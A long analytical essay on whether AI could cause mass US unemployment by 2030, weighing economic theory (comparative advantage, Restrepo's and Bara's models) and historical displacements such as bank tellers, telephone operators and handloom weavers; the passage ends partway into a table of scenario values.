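Economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that every task a machine takes over is lost to people, the lump of labour fallacy. It is a fallacy because the money saved through automation can create work elsewhere. If insurers save $10 billion on claims processing, they can lower premiums, pay higher dividends or raise the wages of their remaining staff. Customers, shareholders or employees then have $10 billion more, and when they spend it on kitchens, holidays or dentistry, they create work for other people. This reasoning is sound, and it rules out the crudest forecasts, which subtract the tasks AI can do from the number of jobs.

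However, it shows only that there will be more work, not that people will do it. *Displacement Is Endogenous*, the simulation in which AI workers apply for positions alongside people, gives a small example. When AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, firms expand from 250 positions to 312, but AI fills more than a third of them, leaving people with about 12 fewer jobs than they would have without AI. About 94 percent of dismissed workers find work again at some point, but they are still worse off because they compete for openings with AI systems that apply several times as often.

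The simulation assumes that AI can do every kind of job on offer. If some of the extra work needs a person, the economists' argument becomes persuasive again, so it matters which work that might be.

### New tasks

Historically, new kinds of work have replaced some of the work lost to automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the labour market as a race between the automation of old tasks and the creation of new ones for people. According to Korinek and colleagues, the pair estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but made up for only about half of it from 1987 to 2017. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues found that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

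That is a strong argument against despair, but the pace is less reassuring. Spread evenly over 78 years, 60 percent comes to about 0.8 percent of employment a year, or some 6 million jobs in five years. Mass unemployment would take about 10 million lasting job losses, and new work also has to replace the jobs that older kinds of automation keep removing. Research by Autor and his colleagues, summarised in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), indicates that the growth of new work depends on whether innovations help workers or replace them.

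The most serious objection is that a general AI might do the new tasks as well. Earlier machines could not. A power loom could not repair other power looms, for example, so people had time to learn each new trade and often kept it for generations. AI could break this pattern by learning new tasks quickly, even if new tasks kept appearing. If a million people a year move into newly invented kinds of work, and each kind takes 30 years to automate, new work eventually employs 30 million people. If AI learns each kind in three years, that total is only 3 million.

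AI may take longer than that to learn a new task, because there are few examples to train on and, while few people do the task, developers have little to gain by training a model on it. But a sufficiently general model would need little special training, and there is no historical example of such a machine.

### Care, repairs and other work in person

Demand also grows for existing occupations. As machines make one kind of product cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on whatever remains hard to automate. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. Inference Magazine notes that agriculture has shrunk from most of national output to less than 1 percent, while health care, education and housing have grown. As people get richer, they also spend more of each extra dollar on these kinds of services. If AI makes paperwork nearly free,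 spending should shift towards nurses, builders and teachers, and former office workers could move into those jobs.

Other occupations would have to absorb a large number of people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 4 million US home health and personal care aides, whose typical pay is about $35,000 a year. If even a third of 10 million displaced office workers became aides, the occupation would nearly double in size. In Levy Yeyati's model, each new arrival slightly lowers pay in the sector that absorbs displaced workers. Better-paid jobs often require a qualification, and a claims clerk can't become a nurse in a few months. About 24 percent of American workers hold a licence or certificate, according to Anthropic.

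Public money also pays for much care and teaching, so employment in those fields grows only if governments spend more. Anthropic proposes that they do, but also points out that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. If income shifts from wages to profits, tax revenue falls as a share of the economy when governments need more money to hire people.

### Comparative advantage

Another argument for continued employment applies even if AI does everything better than people. It comes from the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. They gain because they differ in how much of one product they have to give up to make another.

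Suppose one unit of compute, the computing power that AI runs on, can produce 1,000 memos or 100 care plans for patients in a day, and a person can produce 10 memos or 5 care plans. AI is better at both. But each care plan AI makes means making 10 fewer memos, whereas each one the person makes means only 2 fewer, so the person should make care plans.

Suppose a hospital group has 20 workers and one unit of compute, and needs 100 care plans a day. If the workers write the plans, the compute can produce 1,000 memos. If the compute writes the plans, the workers can produce only 200 memos. The group gets 800 more memos by having the workers write the plans.

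The price of compute also limits what a person can earn from this work. AI would need 0.05 units of compute to produce a person's 5 care plans a day, so no employer will pay more for them than 0.05 units cost. The worker can earn at most $1,000 a day if a unit costs $20,000 a day, and at most $5 if it costs $100. An eight-hour day at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour comes to $58, so once a unit costs less than $1,160 a day, no American employer that has to pay the minimum wage would hire her for this work.

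Better AI can lower her pay even if compute stays expensive. Suppose a unit of compute still costs $20,000 but can now produce 1,000 care plans. The 5 plans she writes in a day would then save only 0.005 units, worth $100. She would do better to switch to memos, where a day's work saves 0.01 units, worth $200. Her maximum pay would still have fallen by four fifths, because AI improved at the task she was best suited to.

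Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do as long as compute is scarce, but not that the work will pay a living wage. Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* raises the possibility that wages could fall while energy, food and housing became more expensive, since machines cannot make more land. If available jobs pay less than benefits or a pension, many people will leave the labour force instead of taking them.

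### If AI could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do all work, including physical work, if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which does not.

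One might expect people to specialise in some of the bottleneck work, as in the hospital example. Restrepo explains why they can't keep it to themselves. The number of people is fixed, so if only people wrote care plans, the economy would have ever more memos and no more care plans. It would eventually pay to put some compute into care plans too. People might still write them, but compute would then set the price. A worker's pay settles at

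A × C

where A is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce, and C is the compute needed to replace her in the task that is hardest for AI among those she can do. In the example above, C was at first 0.05. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but it pays less than A × C, since otherwise firms would automate it.

Growing compute raises output but not this limit on pay, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo does not say when this would happen. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do a person's job, compute would be so scarce that people could still earn a great deal. But language models already write memos with far less computation, so the limit could affect office work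 much sooner than these figures imply.

He also concludes that workers as a group would earn no less than they did before AI. In his proof, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces exactly what it used to. If wages in the AI economy were lower than the value of that output, someone could profit by setting up such a zone, and competition would push wages back up. The result applies only to total wages, so clerks could lose while carers gained. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land and electricity, it would have to outbid data centres for them, and wages could fall below their old level.

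Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gain to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They point to materials that neither people nor AI can readily make, such as rare earth minerals. They also object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, while today's workers already benefit from partial automation. Some work can't be replaced however much compute there is, because customers are paying for a human to do it, as in sport.

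Over the next five years, how the transition to this economy happens matters more than the economy itself. According to Restrepo, if a lack of compute limits automation, it proceeds gradually and pay changes smoothly. But if the limit is which tasks AI has learned to do, each breakthrough automates a task almost at once, and workers who lose their last remaining task take a sudden pay cut. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, since tasks vary greatly in how much compute they need. The developers' forecast is closer to the second case, because it depends on models learning one office task after another.

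### If physical work stays with people

Amodei's and Suleyman's forecasts concern office work, and robots may take much longer to match human hands. In that case physical work becomes a bottleneck for the whole economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to reflect this. (Moravec's paradox is that computers find abstract reasoning easier than walking or picking things up.) In the model, if AI can never do some essential physical task, labour keeps a fixed share of income however much compute there is, and in Bara's example that share is half. The paper's dates for full automation, after about 12 years for office work and 92 for physical work, are only illustrative.

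Even if physical work earns a fixed share of income, a displaced clerk's pay depends on how much office work AI produces. In Bara's example, total output is the square root of office output times physical output, so both are essential. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly between the two, AI takes over all the office work, and every office worker moves to physical work. If AI produces only as much office output as people did, pay falls by 29 percent, because twice as many workers share the income from physical work. If AI doubles office output, pay returns to its old level. If it produces ten times as much, pay more than doubles.

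The clerk's prospects are therefore best if AI is extremely productive at her old job and useless at her new one. She would do much worse if AI were only just good enough to replace her. Predictions of explosive growth from office AI alone also fit badly with predictions of permanently low pay, as long as displaced workers can do the physical work. In the tenfold case, physical workers gain even more if no office workers join them. Their pay more than triples, while the former office workers earn nothing.

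### Who would buy the output

A common objection to forecasts that combine mass unemployment with booming output is that unemployed people can't buy much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* and ask why firms would automate so much that they destroy their own market.

Suppose a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their income. Each displaced task then costs the industry $35 in sales (half of the $70 that workers lose). If there are ten equal firms, the one that automates saves $70 and bears only $3.50 of the lost sales, while its rivals bear the rest, so it will automate. A single owner of all ten firms would bear the whole $35. If each further task is somewhat harder to automate than the last, the firms in this example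 automate nearly twice as much as would be best for their combined profits, and no firm gains by holding back alone.

The simplest version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, relaxing this assumption does not remove the problem, but owners can still spend the money that firms save on other products or invest it in new factories. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Berger asks people who predict rapid growth with mass unemployment what all the extra output would be for. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, though he expects falling wages and painful job changes for some workers.

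If displaced workers had less to spend, owners could still buy data centres, power stations and large houses, and governments could buy weapons. This spending could absorb all the output, even if making it employed few people. A shortage of customers is therefore a weak reason to expect permanent unemployment, but firms' need for customers doesn't guarantee jobs either. Employment would depend on whether the new spending paid for human work.

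The objection is stronger in the short run, because a dismissed clerk cuts her spending within weeks, while a shareholder may take years to invest his gains. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a region where workers' wages support local services. In the model, new jobs only partly offset the loss of local demand unless they replace all the lost earnings and people keep spending them locally. A wave of layoffs could therefore cause a recession in which people also lose jobs that AI can't do.

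Governments have tools for fighting recessions. Korinek, in slides published by the Bank of England, recommends public spending and transfers over interest rate cuts, because rate cuts affect the whole economy while the shortfall in demand is in particular sectors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the sales that other firms lose when a firm automates. In their model, a universal basic income would raise living standards but would not change firms' incentive to automate.

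### Changing occupation in five years

In an ordinary month, about 22 percent of unemployed Americans find a job. Korinek and colleagues calculate that 19 percent of job-finders from cognitive occupations take work outside them. If AI eliminated office work and people kept finding other work at the same rate, about 4 percent of unemployed office workers would find a job each month, and the average wait would be two years. For managers and professionals, only 10 percent of whom leave cognitive work when they find a job, the average wait would be almost four years.

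These waits could be shorter, since people search more widely once their old occupation stops hiring. They could also be longer, because millions of people would be looking at once, often for jobs that employers had not yet created. For this reason, Korinek and colleagues assume in their harsher scenarios that moving into other work is two to four times as hard as normal. If 5 million people were displaced each year, unemployment would rise above 10 percent once the wait reached two years.

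Levy Yeyati varies the speed of automation while holding the total amount fixed. People who lose their jobs have to retrain, and instructors and training places are limited. In his slower case, AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use, and at the peak it displaces 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, or roughly 4.5 million Americans. In the faster case it takes 4.4 years, close to the developers' forecast, and peak displacement is more than three times as high. Retraining capacity stays the same, so the queue grows, and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent.

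The exact figures depend on his assumption about how many people can retrain each year, which nobody knows for AI. Expanding that capacity would help, but the quality of training also matters. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government programmes as mixed, but reports significant income gains from shorter courses linked to particular employers. It also says retraining may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. If unemployment reached about 10 percent and the disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support government measures to slow displacement.

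Firms could also shrink without dismissing anyone. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so cognitive occupations would lose about 12 million people to retirement in five years. That is more than the 10 million lost jobs that mass unemployment would require. But relying on retirements alone would mean hiring almost no newcomers, so graduates would have to find other careers. They could probably do so more easily than a 55-year-old claims clerk, because they have less experience to lose and more years to benefit from training.

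If AI could do only office work, mass unemployment might last for several years, then fade as people retrained and young people chose other occupations. The fourth premise would probably fail over a decade or two. Unemployment would become permanent only if AI and robots also took over physical work, or if the remaining jobs paid too little to attract people who were still looking.

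## What earlier displacements show

No economy has lost a third of its work to machines in five years, so both sides argue from changes that were smaller or slower. People who expect little unemployment cite bank tellers, radiologists and the move out of farming. Goldman Sachs took this view in 2025, when it wrote, as Transformer reported, that predictions of machines replacing labour have "a long history but a poor track record". People who expect high unemployment cite telephone operators, handloom weavers and horses. In several of these cases, the people who cite them tend to leave out what happened later.

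### Bank tellers and the cash machine

American banks began installing cash machines in large numbers in the late 1970s. The machines took over a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. A transaction cost 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). The number of machines rose from 31 per million Americans in 1975 to 1,135 per million in 2000. The number of tellers also rose, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the Ford School at the University of Michigan.

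Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives the usual explanation. Cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, and the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers then opened more branches, increasing the number in urban areas by 43 percent. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and looking after small businesses.

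These figures are slightly less encouraging than the story, because they imply that the number of tellers fell by 7 percent. The average branch employed 35 percent fewer tellers, and a 43 percent increase in branches made up for most of that loss. Banks also had reasons to expand besides cheaper branches. Autor points out, in a passage that Oks quotes, that deregulation in the same years allowed them to open more branches.

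Then the number of tellers fell. In 2010 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 and projected growth of 1 percent by 2020, although it already listed mobile banking among the reasons for weaker demand. *Tellers*, the bureau's August 2026 profile, gives a count of 339,200 for 2025, 39 percent lower than in 2010, and the bureau expects a further 13 percent fall by 2035. The number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. When Bessen's article came out in 2015, it was already a fifth below its 2010 level, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a Federal Reserve data series.

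Oks blames the smartphone. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks, but tellers had other work to do as long as customers came to the branch. Banking apps removed customers' reason to come. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) describes branch numbers across the country as shrinking rapidly after nearly half a century of growth.

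Politicians have misdescribed how cash machines affected bank tellers. Barack Obama used to blame the machines for the loss of teller jobs when hardly any had been lost. J. D. Vance, the vice president, recently cited tellers as his standard example of why technology helps workers, and said there are more of them now than when the machine was invented. He may be literally right compared with 1970, but only because the number of tellers doubled before it fell, and the American workforce has also doubled since 1970.

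The case is good evidence about machines that do part of a job in a market with room to grow, but much weaker evidence about what happens when customers no longer need the process the job was part of. For example, when flight insurance pays out automatically because the airline's records show a delay, customers file no claims and clerks have none to process. Oks similarly doubts that adding AI to existing jobs will displace many people, and expects the large losses to come when somebody builds whole firms around it.

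Banks have mostly been able to cut teller jobs without mass dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 26,800 openings for tellers a year, as people leave for other jobs or retire, while the number of tellers falls by only about 4,500 a year. The losses fall largely on people who would have become tellers. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, advertised vacancies have dropped by almost two thirds since 2010, and only 4 percent of tellers move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer.

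### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that computers would read medical scans better than doctors within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years Hinton allowed for his prediction about radiologists have passed. Deena Mousa reports in *Why AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. The Neiman Institute, which studies health policy for the profession, counted about 37,000 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023 and expects at least a quarter more by 2055. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that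 he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Radiology has been hard to automate, though it ought to have been one of the easier medical jobs because the scans are digital, the findings are fairly standard, and hospitals hold millions of past cases to train on. Radiologists spend only a minority of their time reading scans. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, supervise examinations and teach. Most of the early AI products looked for a single condition, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, so a hospital could buy a dozen and still need someone to check the scans for everything else. Regulators and insurers also expected a doctor to sign the report.

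Very little of the work in radiology was automated, so it is not an example of automation creating jobs, though people sometimes cite it as one. The number of scans grew because the population aged and doctors ordered more of them, while the number of training places limited the supply of radiologists. Both push up pay with or without AI. Hinton's forecast failed mainly on the second premise of the case for mass unemployment, that employers hand the work over. The third premise, that handing it over reduces employment, has hardly been tested in radiology.

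The radiology case is strong evidence against predicting the number of jobs directly from a model's test scores, as Hinton did. It is less reassuring for accounts departments, where fewer laws require a qualified person to sign each piece of work. It may also be unfinished, since bank tellers' jobs looked safe in 2005 too but later declined.

### Leaving the farm

The largest displacement of workers in American history was from agriculture. Farming employed 41 percent of the workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, according to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Tractors, fertiliser and better seed let a few farmers feed everyone, and since people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, most of the jobs disappeared. Yet there was no lasting rise in unemployment over the century, and the share of adults in work grew as women took paid jobs. Autor remarks that no farmer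 in 1900 could have foreseen how many people would work in health care, finance or consumer electronics.

The shift out of farming is the strongest reassuring precedent, because the displacement was enormous and nearly complete. It went well largely because it was slow. Most farmers kept farming until they retired rather than retraining, and their children went into other work with more education. Americans born in 1925 had nearly 11 years of schooling on average, compared with just over 8 for those born in 1890. Where the change came quickly, it was often brutal. After the Second World War, mechanical cotton pickers forced many Southern sharecroppers, a large number of them Black, off the land within a few years.

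The comparison between farm mechanization and AI fails because tractors could not do the jobs that displaced farm families moved into, such as factory work, bookkeeping and teaching.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Operators were nearly all young women, and AT&T, the company that ran most of the network, was the largest employer in the United States. AT&T then began to replace the switchboards with dial telephones and mechanical switches. By 1940, 60 percent of its telephones had dial service.

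AT&T automated telephone switching one city at a time, and each conversion took only a few minutes, so its effects are unusually easy to isolate. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 smaller cities that converted before 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. After a conversion, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

Because women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to follow the displaced telephone operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with similar working women from her own neighbourhood and with operators in cities that had kept their switchboards. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched to dial service who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Former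 operators of any age who still had jobs tended to be in occupations that paid 5 or 6 percent less, and about one in ten had moved to a lower-paid kind of work because of the conversion.

A government survey from the time covered 78 operators in two cities a year after they were displaced. Of these, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found other work in shops, offices and factories, and 27 had done neither. Many of those who had found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

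Younger women did much better. Girls who reached working age after the conversion were as likely to have a job as those who had done so earlier. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in those occupations fell or that the newcomers pushed out other groups. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they converted, so cheaper calls cannot explain the new jobs. The most likely explanation is that other employers found uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired.

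That result is a little less certain than it sounds. Conversion reduced the share of young women working as operators by 0.66 percentage points. The share with any job changed by 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.84 points either way. So the employment figures alone cannot quite rule out, at the usual 95 percent standard, that young women as a group lost one job for every operator's job that disappeared. The growth in office and restaurant work makes this unlikely.

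Both sides can therefore cite the same study accurately. What happened to the operators supports worry about a 45-year-old claims clerk, while the experience of the girls who came after them offers some comfort about today's schoolchildren. But the episode was small, since operators made up about 2 percent of working women and roughly 40 percent of them left every year anyway. The recovery also failed where the wider economy was weak. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, conversion reduced young women's employment.

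The reassurance from this case also depends on young women having had other jobs to go to. A girl who could not become a telephone operator in 1930 could learn to type, but typing and secretarial work are now among the things AI does best. Feigenbaum and Gross are optimistic about modern automation partly because they expect it to take longer than converting a telephone exchange did, which would give young people time to choose other careers. Under the developers' forecast, young people would not have that time.

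### Handloom weavers

Mechanized spinning at first made British hand weavers well off. By the 1780s, spinning mills were producing so much cheap cotton yarn that weavers could barely keep up, and weaving, which was still done by hand, became the bottleneck. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, built his first power loom in the mid-1780s after hearing that there would soon be too few weavers for all the yarn.

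Others took decades to make his loom work well. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 by 1850. By the standard estimates, a cotton weaver working by hand earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806 and about 6 in 1830. There were still some 240,000 of these weavers in 1830, but only about 40,000 by 1850.

Tawil is right that the handloom weavers show large-scale loss from automation would not be unprecedented, but machines were only part of the cause. Much of the fall in the weavers' pay came before 1820, when power looms were still rare, largely because plain weaving was easy to learn and discharged soldiers, Irish migrants and others crowded into it. The power loom then limited what anyone would pay for the same cloth made by hand.

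Many weavers stayed in the trade for years as their pay collapsed. Older men had few other skills, and factories preferred to hire women and children. With no minimum wage and little public support for the unemployed, displacement caused mostly poverty rather than unemployment. It should have this effect where pay can fall freely, as in the simulations by Korinek and colleagues in which office workers keep their jobs but lose two fifths of their pay.

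The history of weaving also offers some reassurance. Bessen notes that power looms eventually cut the labour needed per yard of cloth by 98 percent, yet the number of factory weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth. Their wages rose sharply late in the nineteenth century, though Bessen stresses that they had stagnated for decades until training and skills became standardised. These gains are consistent with the hand weavers' losses, since they went mostly to other people, many of them born later.

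The economic historian Robert Allen found the same delay in Britain as a whole. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), he estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. He argues that the new machinery raised the demand for capital, so profits grew first, and wages caught up only after decades of investment.

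Britain's sixty-year pause in wage growth lasted longer than a working life. Historians dispute how much of it machines caused, because Britain was also at war for much of the time and its population was growing fast. Gregory Clark's wage estimates also show an earlier recovery. For the argument about AI, the pause is better evidence for long wage stagnation than for mass unemployment, but it undermines the claim that workers as a whole always share in the gains from new technology within a reasonable time.

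### The horse

In 1983 the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief warned that people's role in production would shrink, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

The number of horses and mules on American farms grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways spread. Trains carried goods only as far as the station, and horses still had to haul them from there. Petrol engines could do that work too, and the number of horses and mules fell from a peak of about 26 million during the First World War to about 3 million by 1960.

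In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark describes the same collapse in England, where the number of working horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than 2 million in 1924. He observes that there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. Horses kept their comparative advantage throughout, but it did not prevent the collapse.

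Unlike horses, people vote, own property and buy what the economy produces, so they can arrange to share in the output of machines even if nobody needs their labour. Some customers also prefer a person to a machine. People were also not bred for haulage, as many horses were. Most importantly, people can learn other work, while a horse offered little besides its strength.

Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy makes a more careful version of the comparison. He told Transformer that machines made physical strength economically worthless and that AI could do the same to intelligence. People got through the first change because they could sell their intelligence instead. Leontief's analogy becomes a serious concern if machines also match human intelligence and people have nothing else to sell. But people can still do manual work, and others may value their presence, so the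 analogy is premature for a forecast that covers only office work.

US employment has grown from about 101 million people when Leontief gave his warning to more than 160 million now, which is a reason to be cautious about similar forecasts.

### How fast

The cases differ most in speed. The table shows the fall in each occupation's share of all workers, both in total and per five years, the period in the developers' claim. For that claim, the last two rows show the smallest loss that would produce mass unemployment, about 10 million jobs, and the loss from automating every job that people can do entirely from home.

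| Change | Period | Fall in share of all workers (points) | Points per five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank tellers | 2010–2025 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| US telephone operators | 1920–1978 | at most 0.4 | under 0.1 |
| British cotton handloom weavers | 1830–1850 | about 3 | 0.7 |
| US farming, whole century | 1900–2000 | 39 | 2 |
| US farming, fastest decade | 1940–1950 | about 8 | 4 |
| Loss needed for mass unemployment | five years | 6 | 6 |
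| All jobs that can be done from home | five years | 37 | 37 |

Automating all computer-based work by 2030 would displace almost as large a share of workers in five years as left farming in a hundred, which is about nineteen times the average pace of that century. If automation reached most cognitive occupations, the share displaced would be larger than the share that left farming. The job loss needed for mass unemployment is much closer to past rates, at three times the average pace of the move out of farming and only one and a half times its pace in the 1940s.

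People who left farms in the 1940s had unusually good job prospects, because war industries, and then employers in the long boom that followed, were short of workers. The decade also provides the best evidence that an economy can absorb a great many workers quickly. The American armed forces shrank by about 10 million people between 1945 and 1947, when the whole labour force was about 60 million, yet unemployment stayed around 4 percent. This was partly because many women left or lost their wartime jobs. Households also had savings to spend after years without new cars and houses, and the returning men could do the work on offer.

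Competition from Chinese imports, a much smaller shock in less favourable conditions, did lasting damage in the United States. Acemoglu, Autor and several co-authors estimated that it eliminated 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 2 percent of employment over twelve years. The losses were concentrated in particular towns, most of the workers did not move away, and employment in the worst-hit places was still depressed a decade later. Office work is spread more evenly across the country than import-hit industries such as furniture making were, so AI might do less harm to any one town, but it would also leave fewer unaffected places to move to.

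### What separates the good cases from the bad

Part of the difference is how much of the job the machine took over. Bank tellers kept their jobs while machines did only some of their tasks, but lost them when banking apps made branch visits unnecessary. Demand for horses rose with the railway, which replaced only some of their work, and fell when trucks replaced the rest. Farming fits this pattern less well, because machines never took over all farm work, yet its share of employment still fell by 95 percent as people wanted only so much food.

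The speed of a displacement mainly affects who is harmed by it. When the change takes a generation, most of the decline in jobs happens through retirement, and the losses fall on young people who enter some other trade instead. When it takes an afternoon, as it did for the operators, the losses fall on workers whose experience no other employer will pay for. A displacement the size of farming's, compressed into five years, would mostly hurt people in mid-career, and even the young would have to choose a career without knowing which ones would last.

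Overall unemployment probably depends most on whether displaced workers can do other work that employers need. Farmers' sons could work in factories, and young women who might once have become telephone operators could work as typists. Hand weavers had few skills that factory owners wanted and suffered for it, though many of their children found work in the mills. In every case of human displacement, the machine that took the old job could not do the new one.

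These influences are hard to separate because there are so few cases, and they differ in all of these ways and many others. The case of the telephone operators comes closest to isolating one influence, because Feigenbaum and Gross could compare the same machine in cities that were otherwise alike. Their results indicate that the state of the economy also matters. A boom can absorb job losses that would cause unemployment in a slump, so layoffs from AI would be harder to absorb if AI also caused a recession.

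### How people choose their precedents

The conclusions drawn from past displacements depend heavily on the period studied. The number of bank teller jobs doubled in the years up to 2010 but has since fallen by two fifths. The mechanization of weaving looked like a catastrophe in 1840 but a success by 1890.

The records also overrepresent occupations that survived. Bessen found that automation eliminated only one of 271 occupations, but he used the 1950 census list, which left out trades that had already vanished, including large-scale hand weaving. Studies of individual firms have a similar bias. Tawil cites research on Finnish manufacturers that bought advanced machinery between 1994 and 2018 and went on to employ 23 percent more people, but some of that growth may have come from rivals that did not buy the machines and had to shrink.

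Past forecasts of mass unemployment from automation have a poor record. Americans worried so much about automation in the early 1960s that President Johnson set up a national commission on it. When the commission reported in 1966, unemployment was below 4 percent, and it concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. Later forecasts that personal computers, industrial robots and the internet would cause permanent unemployment also failed, though each time someone had argued that the new technology was different from earlier ones.

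The record of earlier inventions deserves weight, but less than the long list of them suggests. Perhaps only steam, electricity, the petrol engine and the computer changed work everywhere at once, and their effects overlapped. About four good outcomes make another more likely but not safe to assume, especially since one of them included sixty years of stagnant wages.

### Whether general AI falls outside the record

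Tawil reports Amodei's argument that AI differs from earlier technologies in how it displaces workers. Earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people with obvious roles, such as loading and operating the machines. AI, he argues, improves within a few years, affects beginners in many professions at once and keeps overcoming the weaknesses that might have given people a role. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment described the result to Transformer as AI "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs".

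If AI can soon learn new work as fast as people do, the historical record is almost no guide to the outcome, because no past machine could learn the next job. Failed predictions about looms and tractors can neither refute nor confirm a prediction about a machine that can. The precedents therefore help only in estimating the risk if AI turns out to be more limited. For example, someone might think there is a 30 percent chance that AI will soon learn new work as fast as people do, and a 50 percent chance of mass unemployment if it does. If she concludes from history that the risk is otherwise only 2 percent, her overall estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 16 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the case that history doesn't cover, so more evidence about bank tellers would barely change it.

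Automating computer-based work is a narrower change than general AI would bring. If AI took over office work and little else, the change would resemble the decline of farm work, when workers moved into other jobs, more than the replacement of horses, which had no other work to move into. It would differ from the decline of farm work only in its pace. History gives fair grounds for expecting people to find other work eventually, but very little reason to expect them to find it by 2030.

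## A model of the US economy to 2030

Unemployment in 2030 would depend on how much office work AI takes over by then and how quickly the people who did that work find other jobs. The most detailed attempt to estimate both is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 working paper by the economists Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Anthropic, which published it, sells AI and could gain from making its product look powerful and the side effects look manageable. Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo were among those who commented on a draft, but they were not asked to endorse its conclusions.

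Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) without assigning them probabilities. They wanted a common framework that would let people who disagree about AI see which number they disagree about.

### What goes into the model

The model sorts workers into the cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4 percent of them, and all other occupations. AI affects tasks only in the cognitive group. Six quantities describe what it does there:

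- m is the share of all the economy's tasks that AI affects, counting each task by what employers pay for it. It was about 14 percent in mid-2026 and cannot exceed 62.4 percent.
- d is the share of those tasks that people actually do with AI. A law firm may review some contracts with AI and others without, and d counts only those with. It was about 10 percent in mid-2026.
- a is the gain on each task done with AI, written as a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.45 means that the cost falls to e^(−0.45), or 64 percent of its old level.
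- ψ (psi) is the share of this work that AI does alone. On the rest, AI helps a worker who still does the task.
- ρ (rho) is the number of new tasks for people that arrive for each task automated.
- μ (mu) measures the friction in changing occupation. It is the chance that an office worker's search leads to a job outside office work, relative to that of someone who comes from there. From how often unemployed people cross between the two groups, Korinek and colleagues put it at 0.17 in ordinary times.

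| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
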